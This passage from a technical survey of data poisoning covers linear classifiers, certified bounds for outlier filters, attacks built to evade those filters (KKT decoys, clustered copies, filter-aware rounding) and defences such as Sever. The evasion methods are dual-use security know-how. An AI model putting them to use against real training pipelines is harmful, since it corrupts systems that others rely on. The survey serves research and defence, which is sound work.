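U* − (victim's combined loss) ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn)

When the loss is convex, some update rules guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero. With the rule used here, it shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. At ε = 3%, the algorithm runs for about 390 rounds on MNIST-1-7, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dataset or the poison fraction grows. Without convexity, neither the regret guarantee nor the bound holds. The derivation of the bound assumes that the defender finds the model with the lowest combined loss, but an attacker could try to trap a non-convex learner in a bad local minimum.

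### Results with the true class averages

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested the oracle version of the combined sphere and slab filter on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained neural network. An SVM trained on the clean data has a test error of about 1% on both datasets.

Neither dataset was easy to poison. Even at ε = 30%, the certified limit on the error was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4%. The training loss under the candidate attack almost reached the upper bound, as the theory predicts. Except at small ε, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so including their loss raised the bound very little. Most of the difference between 4% and the certified limits therefore probably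 comes from using the hinge loss in place of the error rate.

The candidate attack put most of its points close to a single position on the edge of the feasible set. It did more damage than two simpler attacks on the same filter. One added mislabelled copies of clean images, which were too weak, and the other followed the gradient of the test loss and seemed to get stuck.

In the 2012 attack, single poisoned digits did far more damage, but there was no outlier filter. MNIST-1-7 also has 130 times as many images as the 2012 training sets, so the filter probably explains only part of the difference.

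Text was much easier to attack. The Enron dataset has 4,137 emails, classified as spam or legitimate, and the IMDB dataset has 25,000 reviews, classified as positive or negative. The inputs are word counts, so a valid poisoned point must consist of non-negative whole numbers. To calculate the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the whole-number requirement. This enlarges the feasible set, which can only raise the bound, so the bound stays valid. The attack still has to use whole numbers, and they found its points with an integer solver for Enron and by random rounding for IMDB, which was too large for the solver. Both shortcuts widen the gap between the bound and the attack, which was large on both datasets.

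The attack on IMDB nevertheless raised the test error from 12% to 23% with ε = 3%, or 750 added reviews. The attack alone shows that the filter fails even when given the true class averages, so the large gap hardly matters to the conclusion here. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which give an attacker more room without moving the classes further apart.

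### Results with averages from the poisoned data

A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. At ε = 30%, relying on these estimates was enough to make both image datasets vulnerable. On MNIST-1-7, the test error rose to 40% and the hinge loss on the test data rose from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, the error rose to 22% and the loss rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

The attack works by rotating the slab. In the earlier example with 100 features, with 100 clean points in each class and the class averages at −1 and +1 on one axis, the attacker has 60 points at ε = 30%. The attacker labels them all "−" and places them at +3 on this axis and at 2.3 on a second axis, where the classes do not differ. A slab filter using the true averages would remove these points, because they lie 4 units from their class average along the line between the classes and the filter allows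 about 1.

But the 60 points pull the estimated average of the "−" class from (−1, 0) to about (0.5, 0.87), while the "+" average stays at (1, 0). This turns the line between the averages by 60 degrees. The poisoned points now lie in a direction perpendicular to this line from the new "−" average, so their distance from it along the line is nearly zero and the slab filter keeps them. The sphere filter also keeps them, since they are only 2.9 units from the new average and the radius is about 10.

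The same attack fails when there is very little poison. At ε = 1% the attacker has 2 points, which barely move the average. To pass the slab filter at +3 on the first axis, these points would have to lie about 17 units from their class average, and the sphere filter would remove them. This is consistent with the experiments, where Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets for ε up to 5%. The highest training loss for MNIST-1-7 in this range was 0.12. They describe the dataset as safe at this level, although a loss of 0.12 only limits the error to about 12%, compared with 1% on clean data.

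The certificates for data-dependent filters are also less reliable. The feasible set now depends on all the poisoned points together, so the algorithm can't search for the worst point in isolation, and the argument that closes the gap between bound and attack no longer applies. For an SVM with two classes, the best attack against a given model needs at most four distinct positions. Steinhardt and colleagues fixed the share of the poison at each position, then found the positions with a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation over matrices). They chose the shares by random sampling, which can miss the true maximum, and the calculated bound would then be too low.

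Later results on MNIST-1-7 show that testing a defense with a single attack can be misleading. At ε = 30%, Koh and colleagues tried a gradient attack that treated the filter as fixed, which raised the error by only 1.1 percentage points. When the attack accounted for the filter's movement, the error rose by 7.5 points. The semidefinite program had already found an attack that added 39 points. A defender who had tried only the gradient attacks would have concluded that the filter worked reasonably well.

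### What "certified" means here

Steinhardt and colleagues intend their bounds as a tool for assessing a defence while it is being designed. Despite the word "certified", they explicitly say that they do not offer a guarantee for a working system. The calculation needs the clean data without the poison, and a defender who could separate the two would not need a filter. A designer can instead run the calculation on several public datasets that resemble the data the system will receive. Good results would justify more confidence in the filter, but the contrast between MNIST-1-7 and IMDB suggests that this confidence doesn't extend to very different data.

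The bound also applies only to a model trained to the minimum of a convex loss. This excludes neural networks, whose certificates use other methods, such as a vote among many separately trained models. It also excludes some linear classifiers, such as those that update after each new example. The order in which the poison arrives is irrelevant when the defender trains on the complete dataset, but it can matter for these classifiers if an attacker can watch them change. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that earlier certificates, including the one from 2017, assume an attacker who poisons the data once, before training. They derive a bound on the long-run average loss when each new example has a fixed probability of being poisoned and the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the current model. So far they can calculate this bound only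 for estimating an average and for linear classifiers with two classes, and the calculation also requires knowing the distribution of the clean data.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a method that aims to remove the approximations by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the predictions on a given test set as one large optimisation problem. If a solver finishes, it gives the best possible attack and the exact damage that attack does, for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. However, solving the problem can take too long. On a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still gave a valid bound, but not an exact one.

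In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels and wants to change the prediction for one test point. They prove that calculating a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Exact calculation may therefore be infeasible for large datasets, and they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

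Each of the 2017 certificates covers only the filter it was calculated for. The method can in principle handle any fixed filter, if the defender can find the worst point that the filter lets through. That is harder for filters that depend on the trained model, such as one that discards the training points with the highest loss. Koh and colleagues left open whether the framework could include such a filter, and instead tested the filter against attacks.

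## Poison designed to pass outlier filters

The filter that discards high-loss points was one of five that Koh and colleagues attacked in 2018. Each of the five scores every training point by how unusual it looks and removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The defender then trains a linear SVM on what is left. Two of the five are the sphere and slab filters from 2017. The other three work as follows:

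- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and scores each point by its loss under that model.
- The singular-value filter finds the few directions that account for 95% of the data's total squared length, and scores a point by how much of it lies outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter scores a point by the distance to its fifth-closest neighbour.

A few poisoned points can easily distort the loss, singular-value and nearest-neighbour filters, because these depend on the details of a dataset that the attacker has partly supplied. The sphere and slab filters depend only on the class averages, and 3% poison barely moves those averages as long as the sphere filter removes very distant points. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this division is not rigorous, but it suggests a different way to evade each group.

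### Placing the poison close together

If an attacker submits six copies of one point, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps all six, however far they are from the real data. Copies also help against the singular-value filter, which is more likely to treat a direction as normal when many points lie along it. They help against the loss filter because a model that fits one copy fits them all. On the Enron spam data, ε = 3% is 124 emails, so fitting one point copied 124 times can reduce the training loss by up to 124 times as much as fitting a lone outlier. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy so that a defender can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

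Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker poisoning a two-class SVM loses no power by placing all the poison at two distinct points, one for each label, instead of spreading it out. The proof uses the condition that the gradients of all the training points and the penalty add up to zero at the SVM's solution. The poison affects this condition only through the sum of its own gradients.

For the hinge loss, the gradient at a point (x, y) is −yx if the point has a positive loss, and zero otherwise. Suppose 50 poisoned points labelled "+" have positive losses. Replacing them with 50 copies of their average leaves the sum of the gradients unchanged. The average still has a positive loss, because its y⟨θ,x⟩ is an average of numbers below 1. It also passes the filter if the feasible set is convex, meaning that the set contains everything between any two of its points. After the same replacement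 for the label "−", the poisoned points occupy only two positions, and the SVM learns exactly the same θ.

The result also holds for logistic regression. An SVM with k classes needs at most k(k − 1) positions, which is 90 for the ten digits. The proof assumes a fixed filter. When the filter depends on the data, concentrating the poison at fewer positions also changes the filter, but Koh and colleagues argue that this will usually make the poison look more normal.

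### Building the filters into the search

Copying a point does not help it pass the sphere and slab filters, so the attacker has to search for harmful points that both filters accept. With so little poison, the attacker can calculate both filters from the clean data and treat them as fixed. Recalculating them during the search added only a few percentage points to the error on Enron.

Text poses a further problem because word counts must be whole numbers. Suppose the search returns a point with a count of 0.1 for each of 400 words. Its squared length is 400 × 0.01 = 4. If the attacker rounds each count up to 1 with probability 0.1 and down to 0 otherwise, about 40 words end up with a count of 1, and the squared length is about 40. The rounded point is about three times as long as the original and may now fall outside the sphere. Koh and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected squared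 distance after rounding, which they can express as linear constraints. They also repeat each rounded point two or three times so that rounding doesn't scatter the poison too widely.

### Three approximations to the bilevel problem

Even with a fixed feasible set, nobody can solve the attacker's bilevel problem exactly at this scale. Koh and colleagues approximate it in three ways.

The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss. At each step it retrains the model, uses the influence function to estimate how moving a poisoned point would change the test loss, moves the point, and then returns it to the nearest position in the feasible set. Earlier gradient attacks worked similarly, but this one moves only two distinct points, uses the improved rounding, and smooths the kink in the hinge loss. The attacker doesn't have to guess what the poisoned model should look like. However,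 each step takes a lot of computation because it involves the inverse Hessian, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum.

The KKT attack starts by choosing the model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. Koh and colleagues call its weights decoy parameters. A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If its loss on the clean data were high, the defender would instead learn another model that fit the clean and poisoned data better. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues add copies of some test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and train on the result. Varying the choice of examples and the number of copies gave them 48 candidates for Enron and 18 for IMDB.

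For a given decoy, the attacker only has to find poison that makes the gradients add up to zero there. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss and the penalty at the decoy. The poison consists of a point x₊ labelled "+" and a point x₋ labelled "−", with poison fractions ε₊ and ε₋ that add up to ε. The attack solves

minimise over x₊, x₋: ‖g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²

with both points in the feasible set and neither safely on its own side of the boundary. If the minimum is zero, the defender learns the decoy exactly. The problem is convex once ε₊ and ε₋ are fixed, so the attacker tries seven ways of dividing ε and solves each with standard software. No step requires the inverse Hessian. The decoy also makes the loss filter manageable. That filter depends on the poisoned model, which the attacker doesn't know in advance, but if the attack works, this model will be close to the decoy. The attacker can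 therefore require each poisoned point to have a low loss under the decoy. Reaching the decoy exactly turned out to be unnecessary, and aiming at an unattainable one sometimes did more damage than hitting a modest one.

The third attack improves the 2017 min-max algorithm, which repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current model. When ε is small, the final model may not fit these points, in which case they do little damage and the loss filter can easily find them. The improved version adds only points that also have a low loss under a decoy, so each new point pulls the model towards the decoy. It uses training loss in place of test loss, so it works only for availability attacks. Unlike the other two attacks, it chooses the poison's labels as it runs, which makes it practical with many classes. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to at least 13.7% against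 the sphere and loss filters.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

All the attacks in the table use ε = 3%, and the filters are calculated from the clean data. Each error is the attack's lowest across the five filters.

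### How much the results show

With 124 added emails, the min-max attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and with 750 added reviews it raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%. Older methods did much less against the same filters. The basic gradient attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%, and the 2017 min-max algorithm, even with the improved rounding, reached only 10% against the loss filter. A label-flipping attack added about 2 percentage points against the sphere filter alone. Koh and colleagues call the existing attacks ineffective, which is a little strong, since some of them tripled the error.

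The experiments favoured the attacker in several ways. The filters removed only 5% of each class, whereas those in the 2017 experiments each removed 30%, so the rise from 23% to 29% on IMDB is not entirely due to a better attack. The defender used only one filter at a time. The attacker also knew the test examples and made the decoys from them, so some of the damage may be specific to those examples, particularly on Enron, which has only 1,035 test examples. The poison was also not clean-label, and a person might have noticed it, since a valid set of word counts may not correspond to a sensible email.

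The attacker also knew how the defender trains. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss to the logistic loss, or stopped training after one pass through the data, the attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage. They recommend that attackers leave a safety margin when evading this filter. The result suggests that the loss filter is more useful when the attacker has to guess how the defender trains.

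### Why stronger regularisation can help the attacker

Koh and colleagues also tested the penalty on large weights, which Barreno and colleagues had proposed as a defence in 2006. They varied the defender's penalty from one tenth to ten times the value the attacker expected. In the attack on the sphere filter, test error generally rose as the penalty got stronger. The poisoned points and the filter's decisions stayed the same throughout, so the change in error must have come from the model.

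Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model has less freedom to fit the clean and poisoned points together. Enron has more features (5,116) than emails (4,137), so a weakly penalised SVM can probably fit a few odd emails with weights that hardly affect the rest. A strong penalty discourages this solution, and the model loses accuracy on clean data instead. The result also suggests that the attacks don't depend on overfitting, because if they did, a stronger penalty should have weakened them.

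How much this helps the attacker depends on the filter and the attack. With the weakest penalty, the error from the influence attack fell below 10%, while the min-max attack still caused 22% error. A stronger penalty could also make the loss filter more effective, because some of the poison no longer had a low loss under the changed model.

### Reaching a chosen model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that guarantees the defender will learn a model close to the decoy, which the KKT attack does not. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, finds the point whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the decoy, adds that point to the poison, and repeats. With a convex loss and a suitable penalty, the largest such difference shrinks towards zero at a rate of about (log T)/T,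 where T is the number of poison points added. Decoys that already fit the clean data well are easier to reach.

Suya and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of poison points an attacker needs to reach a given target model. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the target's total loss on the clean data is 300 higher than another model's, and each permitted point adds at most 2 more to the other model's loss than to the target's. The attacker then needs at least 150 points. With fewer, the other model would still have the lower total loss, and the defender would learn it instead.

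For an SVM on census data, where the goal was to misclassify one group of people, the attack used 1,866 points, and the lower bound on the number needed was 1,667. The attack was further from optimal on MNIST-1-7, where it used 1,737 points against a bound of 874 to reach an error of about 5%. These bounds apply to the specific model the attack produced, so a different model with the same error might need less poison. Against SVMs, the attack by Suya and colleagues did about as much overall damage as the KKT attack. Against logistic regression, where the KKT problem is no longer convex, it did much more. With 3,907 added points on MNIST-1-7, it raised the error to 12.9%, while the KKT attack left it at 2.9%. Suya and colleagues did not test any filters.

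### Sever

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated outlier detector would be enough. Even a filter based on the exact distribution of the clean data could let through points that are individually plausible but harmful together. In the earlier 100-feature example, a typical clean point lies about 10 units from its class average. If each feature follows a bell curve, a point 10 units away along the first axis is just as probable, so the filter has no basis for removing it. But if the attacker adds points equal to 3% of the data at that position, the average moves by 0.3 and the variance along the first axis rises from 1 to about 3.8.

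A defender can detect the attack from the rise in variance if they measure it in the right direction. Checking each feature separately would work here but would miss a shift spread across many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that modern methods in robust statistics therefore search for directions in which the data are distorted and remove the points with the most influence in those directions.

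Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply this idea to the gradients of the training loss:

1. Train a model on all the remaining points.
2. Calculate the gradient of each point's loss at the trained model, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in this direction, and remove points with the highest scores.
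5. Repeat until the variance in this direction is small enough.

Poison is hard to hide from this procedure because it needs large gradients to offset those of the clean data. Ignoring the penalty, the clean and poisoned gradients cancel at the trained model, so if the average clean loss still has a slope of g in some direction, the poisoned points must have an average slope of −g/ε. With g = 0.1 and ε = 1%, that is −10. These points add about ε(g/ε)² = g²/ε to the variance in that direction, which is 1 in this case. If the procedure stops only when the variance in every direction is below a constant times σ², then g can be at most about σ√ε. Placing the poisoned points close together gets past the nearest-neighbour filter but doesn't help here, because identical points have identical gradients.

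The formal guarantee has the same form. It assumes that, for every model under consideration, the gradients of the clean points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average close to the true average gradient. Sever then finds, with probability at least 9/10, a model at which the slope of the true loss is at most proportional to σ times the square root of the poisoned share. The bound holds whether the attacker replaces clean points or only adds poison, and it does not grow with the number of features. If the loss is convex, the model's loss is also close to the lowest possible.

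The guarantee is much weaker for an SVM. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the extra hinge loss is at most proportional to the fourth root of the poisoned share, ignoring logarithmic factors. When 1% of the data is poisoned, the fourth root is 0.32, which would be a large loss on a dataset like Enron. The theorem also requires a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the poisoned share. For Enron at 1%, this ratio is about 500,000, more than 100 times the number of emails. The theorem therefore gives a reason why the method might work but is of little use for predicting how well it works on Enron.

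### Sever on the Enron data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron against an attack algorithm from Koh and colleagues, run with 96 settings. At ε = 1%, the worst of these attacks raised Sever's error from 3% on clean data to 7.3%. The worst errors for the other defences they tried, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient size, ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

At ε = 3%, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the error stayed below about 7% for 42 of 48 attacks and was much higher for the other six. In those six, the first trained model classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever gave them low scores. After Sever removed other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified the remaining ones, and their scores rose. Two rounds of filtering were too few to catch them, but with a third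 round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

Unlike the version of Sever in the theorem, the version in these experiments removes a fixed share of the points in a fixed number of rounds, and that share depends on ε, which a real defender would not know. Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round only after seeing the attacks succeed. Most importantly, the attack algorithm was not designed to evade Sever. They chose the settings that hurt Sever most, but an attacker who included Sever's scores in the optimisation might do better. Koh and colleagues suggested such a test as future work.

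In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested Sever and two other defences on models that predict a number, such as a house price. Their attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses, and balances damage to the model against the risk of detection, which is highest for points far from the predictions of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the defences left the model worse off than no defence, probably because they removed genuine points and left the poison, which then made up a larger share of the data. The results for neural networks were similar, and somewhat worse on one dataset. Their own defence, BayesClean, rates points by how uncertain the model is about its predictions, and they report that it does better when the attack is stealthy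 and there is a lot of poison.

These attacks use much more poison than the 3% in the Enron experiments. When the attacker ignored detection, the defences helped as long as the poison made up a small share of the training set, for example less than 15%. The calculation for Sever may explain why the amount matters. At ε = 1%, the poisoned points need an average slope of 10 to balance a slope of 0.1 in the clean loss. At ε = 25%, they need an average slope of only 0.4, and if the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1, many clean points have steeper slopes than that.

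## Why some datasets resist poisoning and others do not

In the worst case, poison costs even the best possible learner some accuracy. The proof uses the malicious-noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. The learner asks for training examples one at a time. With probability 1 − β it gets a correctly labelled example from the true distribution, and with probability β it gets whatever an adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. The learner has to find, with high probability, a rule with an error below α, whatever the true rule and the distribution are. In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can do this unless

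β < α/(1 + α)

The proof shows that at this limit an adversary can make the training data look the same whichever of two rules is correct. Kearns and Li use four different inputs because they count errors separately for each class, but a simpler example with a single error rate shows the idea. Suppose one newsletter makes up 3% of a company's mail, and a clean training set of 1,000 emails contains 30 copies of it, all correctly labelled. The two rules disagree only about whether this newsletter is spam or legitimate. The attacker adds 30 more copies with the wrong label, so the learner sees 30 labelled "spam" and 30 labelled "legitimate" whichever rule is correct. It can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 3% of all future mail.

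The attacker supplied 30 of the 1,030 emails, so β = 0.03/1.03, or about 2.9%. The bound is simpler in terms of the poison fraction ε, which is measured relative to the clean data. Since β = ε/(1 + ε), the condition β < α/(1 + α) means ε < α. An attacker who adds 3% poison can therefore force an error of at least about 3% for some distribution.

Collecting more data doesn't help if the proportions stay the same. Even below the limit, the learner may need a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is how far β is from the limit and d measures how varied the candidate rules are (for linear classifiers, roughly the number of features). Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

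The damage depends on which examples the attacker corrupts. If 3% of the labels were wrong at random, only about one of the 30 newsletters would be mislabeled, and the learner would easily learn the rule. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learners can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random label errors, provided the error rate stays clearly below one half. In several adversarial models, by contrast, the learner's error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

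The newsletter attack also needs wrong labels, so it fails against a defender who checks every label by hand. It works only if the targeted group of inputs is small enough for the mislabelled copies to outnumber the correctly labelled ones. If the newsletter made up 20% of the mail, the attacker's 30 copies would be outnumbered by 200 correctly labelled ones. The bound applies to the worst-case distribution, so poisoning can do less damage on a particular dataset.

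### What the learner adds

A learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set comes close to this floor, because the poison can add at most ε to its error on the clean training data. Kearns and Li prove that, with enough data, a learner that only nearly minimises the number of mistakes reaches an error below α as long as β is less than about α/4.

However, finding such a rule is computationally hard. Shen (2024) reports in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* that Kearns and Li's efficient algorithm tolerates only a malicious share on the order of α/d, which is close to zero when the number of features, d, is in the thousands.

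SVMs avoid the hard problem by minimising the hinge loss, but this can make them much more vulnerable to poisoning. With ε = 3%, the attacks on the Enron emails raised the error by over 20 percentage points, even with a filter. A learner with plenty of clean data and unlimited computing time could have kept the increase to about 3 points. Most of the damage therefore comes from the hinge loss and the shortage of data, since Enron has more features than emails.

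*Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) proved that a small margin makes every learner that minimises a convex substitute for the error count vulnerable to poisoning. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and no clean point lies closer than γ to the true boundary. To guarantee an error of α, such a learner can tolerate a malicious share of the training data of at most order αγ. The gradient of the hinge loss suggests why. A clean point close to the boundary may pull the weights in the right direction with strength only γ, while a poisoned point can pull the other way with strength up to 1. If γ is 0.1, one poisoned point can therefore cancel ten clean points close to the boundary.

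Long and Servedio also give an efficient algorithm that does not minimise a convex loss, but it improves noise tolerance only by a factor on the order of √log(1/γ), which is about 1.5 for γ = 0.1. So replacing the SVM with another efficient learner may not help much unless the data are better than the worst case.

### Data that rule out the worst case

The newsletter is an easy target because so few training examples bear on it. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) describes data without such isolated points. For a direction w, the "pancake" of a point (x, y) contains every example whose value of y⟨w,x⟩ is within a small distance τ of that point's value. The data satisfy the dense pancakes condition if, in every direction, nearly every point's pancake contains at least a fixed share of the data. To get one of these points misclassified, the poison has to outweigh its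 whole pancake. Shen reports that under this condition, and with a large enough margin γ, ordinary hinge-loss minimisation tolerates a share of malicious examples on the order of γ instead of αγ.

Shen's own algorithm goes further and tolerates a constant share of poisoned points, which doesn't shrink with α or γ. It first looks for weights on the training examples that keep the weighted variance low in every direction, so a group of poisoned points that stretches the data in one direction gets less weight. It then minimises the weighted hinge loss. Sever uses a similar idea, but it measures the variance of the gradients and removes points instead of reweighting them.

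The guarantee requires the clean data to come from at most 64 compact clusters, each with a log-concave distribution (a family that includes the bell curve), and to leave a wide enough gap around the true boundary. The constant share in the theorem is 1/2³², or less than one example in four billion. Shen made little effort to improve this number, but says the approach can't get close to the theoretical maximum of one half. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for showing that the floor disappears when the classes are compact and far apart.

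Later work extends the result to other linear problems. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, consider a rule that depends on only s of the d features. Their algorithm also tolerates a constant share of malicious examples. The number of examples it needs grows with s² and only a power of log d, so adding irrelevant features increases that number only slightly. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) adapts the hinge loss and the pancake condition to more than two classes.

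### The best attack on two bell curves

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks on linear classifiers with no filter, at ε = 3%. The four attacks usually did about the same damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. Against an SVM, the best attack increased the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and 31.9 percentage points on Enron.

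This could mean that MNIST-1-7 resists poisoning, or that all four attacks happen to be poor at it. To investigate, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack in a case simple enough to solve exactly:

- The input is a single number. The two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with averages μ₋ and μ₊, where μ₋ ≤ μ₊, and the same standard deviation σ.
- The attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u, with either label. The limit u is at least 1, and |μ₋ + μ₊| is at most 2(u − 1), which keeps the middle of the data away from the ends.
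- The victim has unlimited data and minimises the hinge loss of a score wx + b, where w can only be +1 or −1.

Under these assumptions, the best attack uses its whole budget at the two ends of the interval. It puts points labelled "+" at −u and points labelled "−" at u, in some proportion that depends on the case. The resulting error takes one of two forms:

if the poison can flip w to −1: Φ((μ₊ − μ₋)/2σ)

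if it cannot: ½Φ((μ₋ − μ₊ + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((μ₋ − μ₊ − 2s)/2σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and s is the furthest the poison can shift the boundary.

With class averages of −1 and +1, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 3%, the clean error is 15.9%. If w stays at +1, the poison can shift the boundary by only 0.075, and the error is still 15.9% to one decimal place. Moving the poison further out doesn't increase the shift, because every point with a positive hinge loss contributes a gradient of the same size for b.

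Whether the poison flips w depends on its distance u. With w = +1, the clean data have an average hinge loss of 0.40, and each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u when the attacker divides the poison equally between the ends. With w = −1, the clean loss is 2.01 and the poison has zero loss. The victim therefore switches to −1 when 0.40 + 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 2.01, at u ≈ 53, and the error rises from 15.9% to 84.1%.

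The three quantities in the theorem affect this threshold in the expected way. Moving the class averages to −2 and +2 raises it from 53 to about 96, while halving only the standard deviation raises it to about 59. A smaller feasible interval keeps the attacker below the threshold. The jump is sudden partly because the weight in this setup must be +1 or −1, whereas a real SVM can shrink its weights towards zero. Suya and colleagues left the general case for future work.

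For data with many features they prove only an upper limit. For the hinge loss, it is

test error ≤ L(θ_c) + ε(1 + width)

where θ_c is the model that minimises the loss on clean data, L(θ_c) is its average clean loss, and the width is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that θ_c gives to any point in the feasible set. This is the same argument as in the 2017 certificates, with θ_c in place of the model that gives the lowest bound. Class separation and variance enter through the clean loss, which is low when most points are well clear of the boundary.

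The limit is far above the damage that any attack has achieved. Even after searching for a better model than θ_c, Suya and colleagues got an approximate limit of 20.1% on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 3%, while the best attack reached an error of 3.6%. On Dogfish, the limit was 34.9% and the best attack reached 8.7%. The theory therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that MNIST-1-7 resists all attacks.

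### Predicting the damage on real data

To apply the theory to real datasets, Suya and colleagues measure three quantities along the clean classifier's weight vector. The separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, the spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and the width is defined as above. Multiplying the weights by ten would multiply all three quantities by ten, so the researchers use the ratios separation/spread and separation/width. Both ratios should be high for a dataset that is hard to poison.

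| Dataset | Clean error | Added by best attack | Separation/spread | Separation/width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
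| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The figures are for SVMs at ε = 3%. The two ratios clearly separate the three resistant datasets from the two versions of Enron, but clean error is a poor predictor of resistance. Suya and colleagues made the filtered version of Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary. This reduced the clean error almost to zero but made the data no harder to poison.

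Enron's feasible set is about 100 times as wide as the distance between the classes (separation/width = 0.01). The set limits each word count separately to the range found in the data, so one poisoned email can combine extreme counts for many words, which genuine emails rarely do.

Within the groups, the ratios match the damage less closely. Adult has the highest ratios but not the smallest damage, and its ratios depend on which test points are included. Suya and colleagues used only the points that the clean model classified correctly, reasoning that these are the ones an attack can turn into new errors. When they included all test points, Adult's separation/spread fell from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although Adult is much harder to poison. The seven datasets also include three pairs of digits from MNIST and two versions of Enron, so they are less varied than seven unrelated datasets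 would be.

The figure for Dogfish is uncertain for a different reason. The attacker knew the test photographs, and the attack mostly worsened predictions on them. At ε = 3%, the poisoned model misclassified 31.8% of the test photographs but only 6.5% of the clean training photographs. Suya and colleagues therefore considered the errors on both sets.

Changing the feasible set directly gives better evidence of cause and effect. In MNIST-1-7, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the best attack within that range added 2.4 points to the error. It added 3.6 points when poisoned images could go up to 2, 7.8 with a limit of 5, and 15.6 with a limit of 10. The clean data stayed the same, so only the feasible set can explain the increase. These brighter images would not be valid in practice.

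A similar test of class separation was less conclusive. Suya and colleagues repeatedly replaced the digits furthest from the boundary with copies of those nearest to it. Damage rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points while clean error stayed near 1%. But separation/width fell along with separation/spread, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

Filters help by narrowing the feasible set. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 10%, the sphere and slab filters together reduced the damage from 7.7 points to 1.0. On Enron at ε = 3%, they raised separation/width from 0.01 to 0.11, not far below the figure for the digits 4 and 9, but the attack still caused 25.6 points of damage. Enron's separation/spread remained at 1.18, which suggests that a narrower feasible set can't make up for classes that overlap so much.

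### Whether better features help

If separation matters this much, a defender could try to improve it by changing the features. A common way is to pass each input through a pretrained neural network and train a linear classifier on the network's activations.

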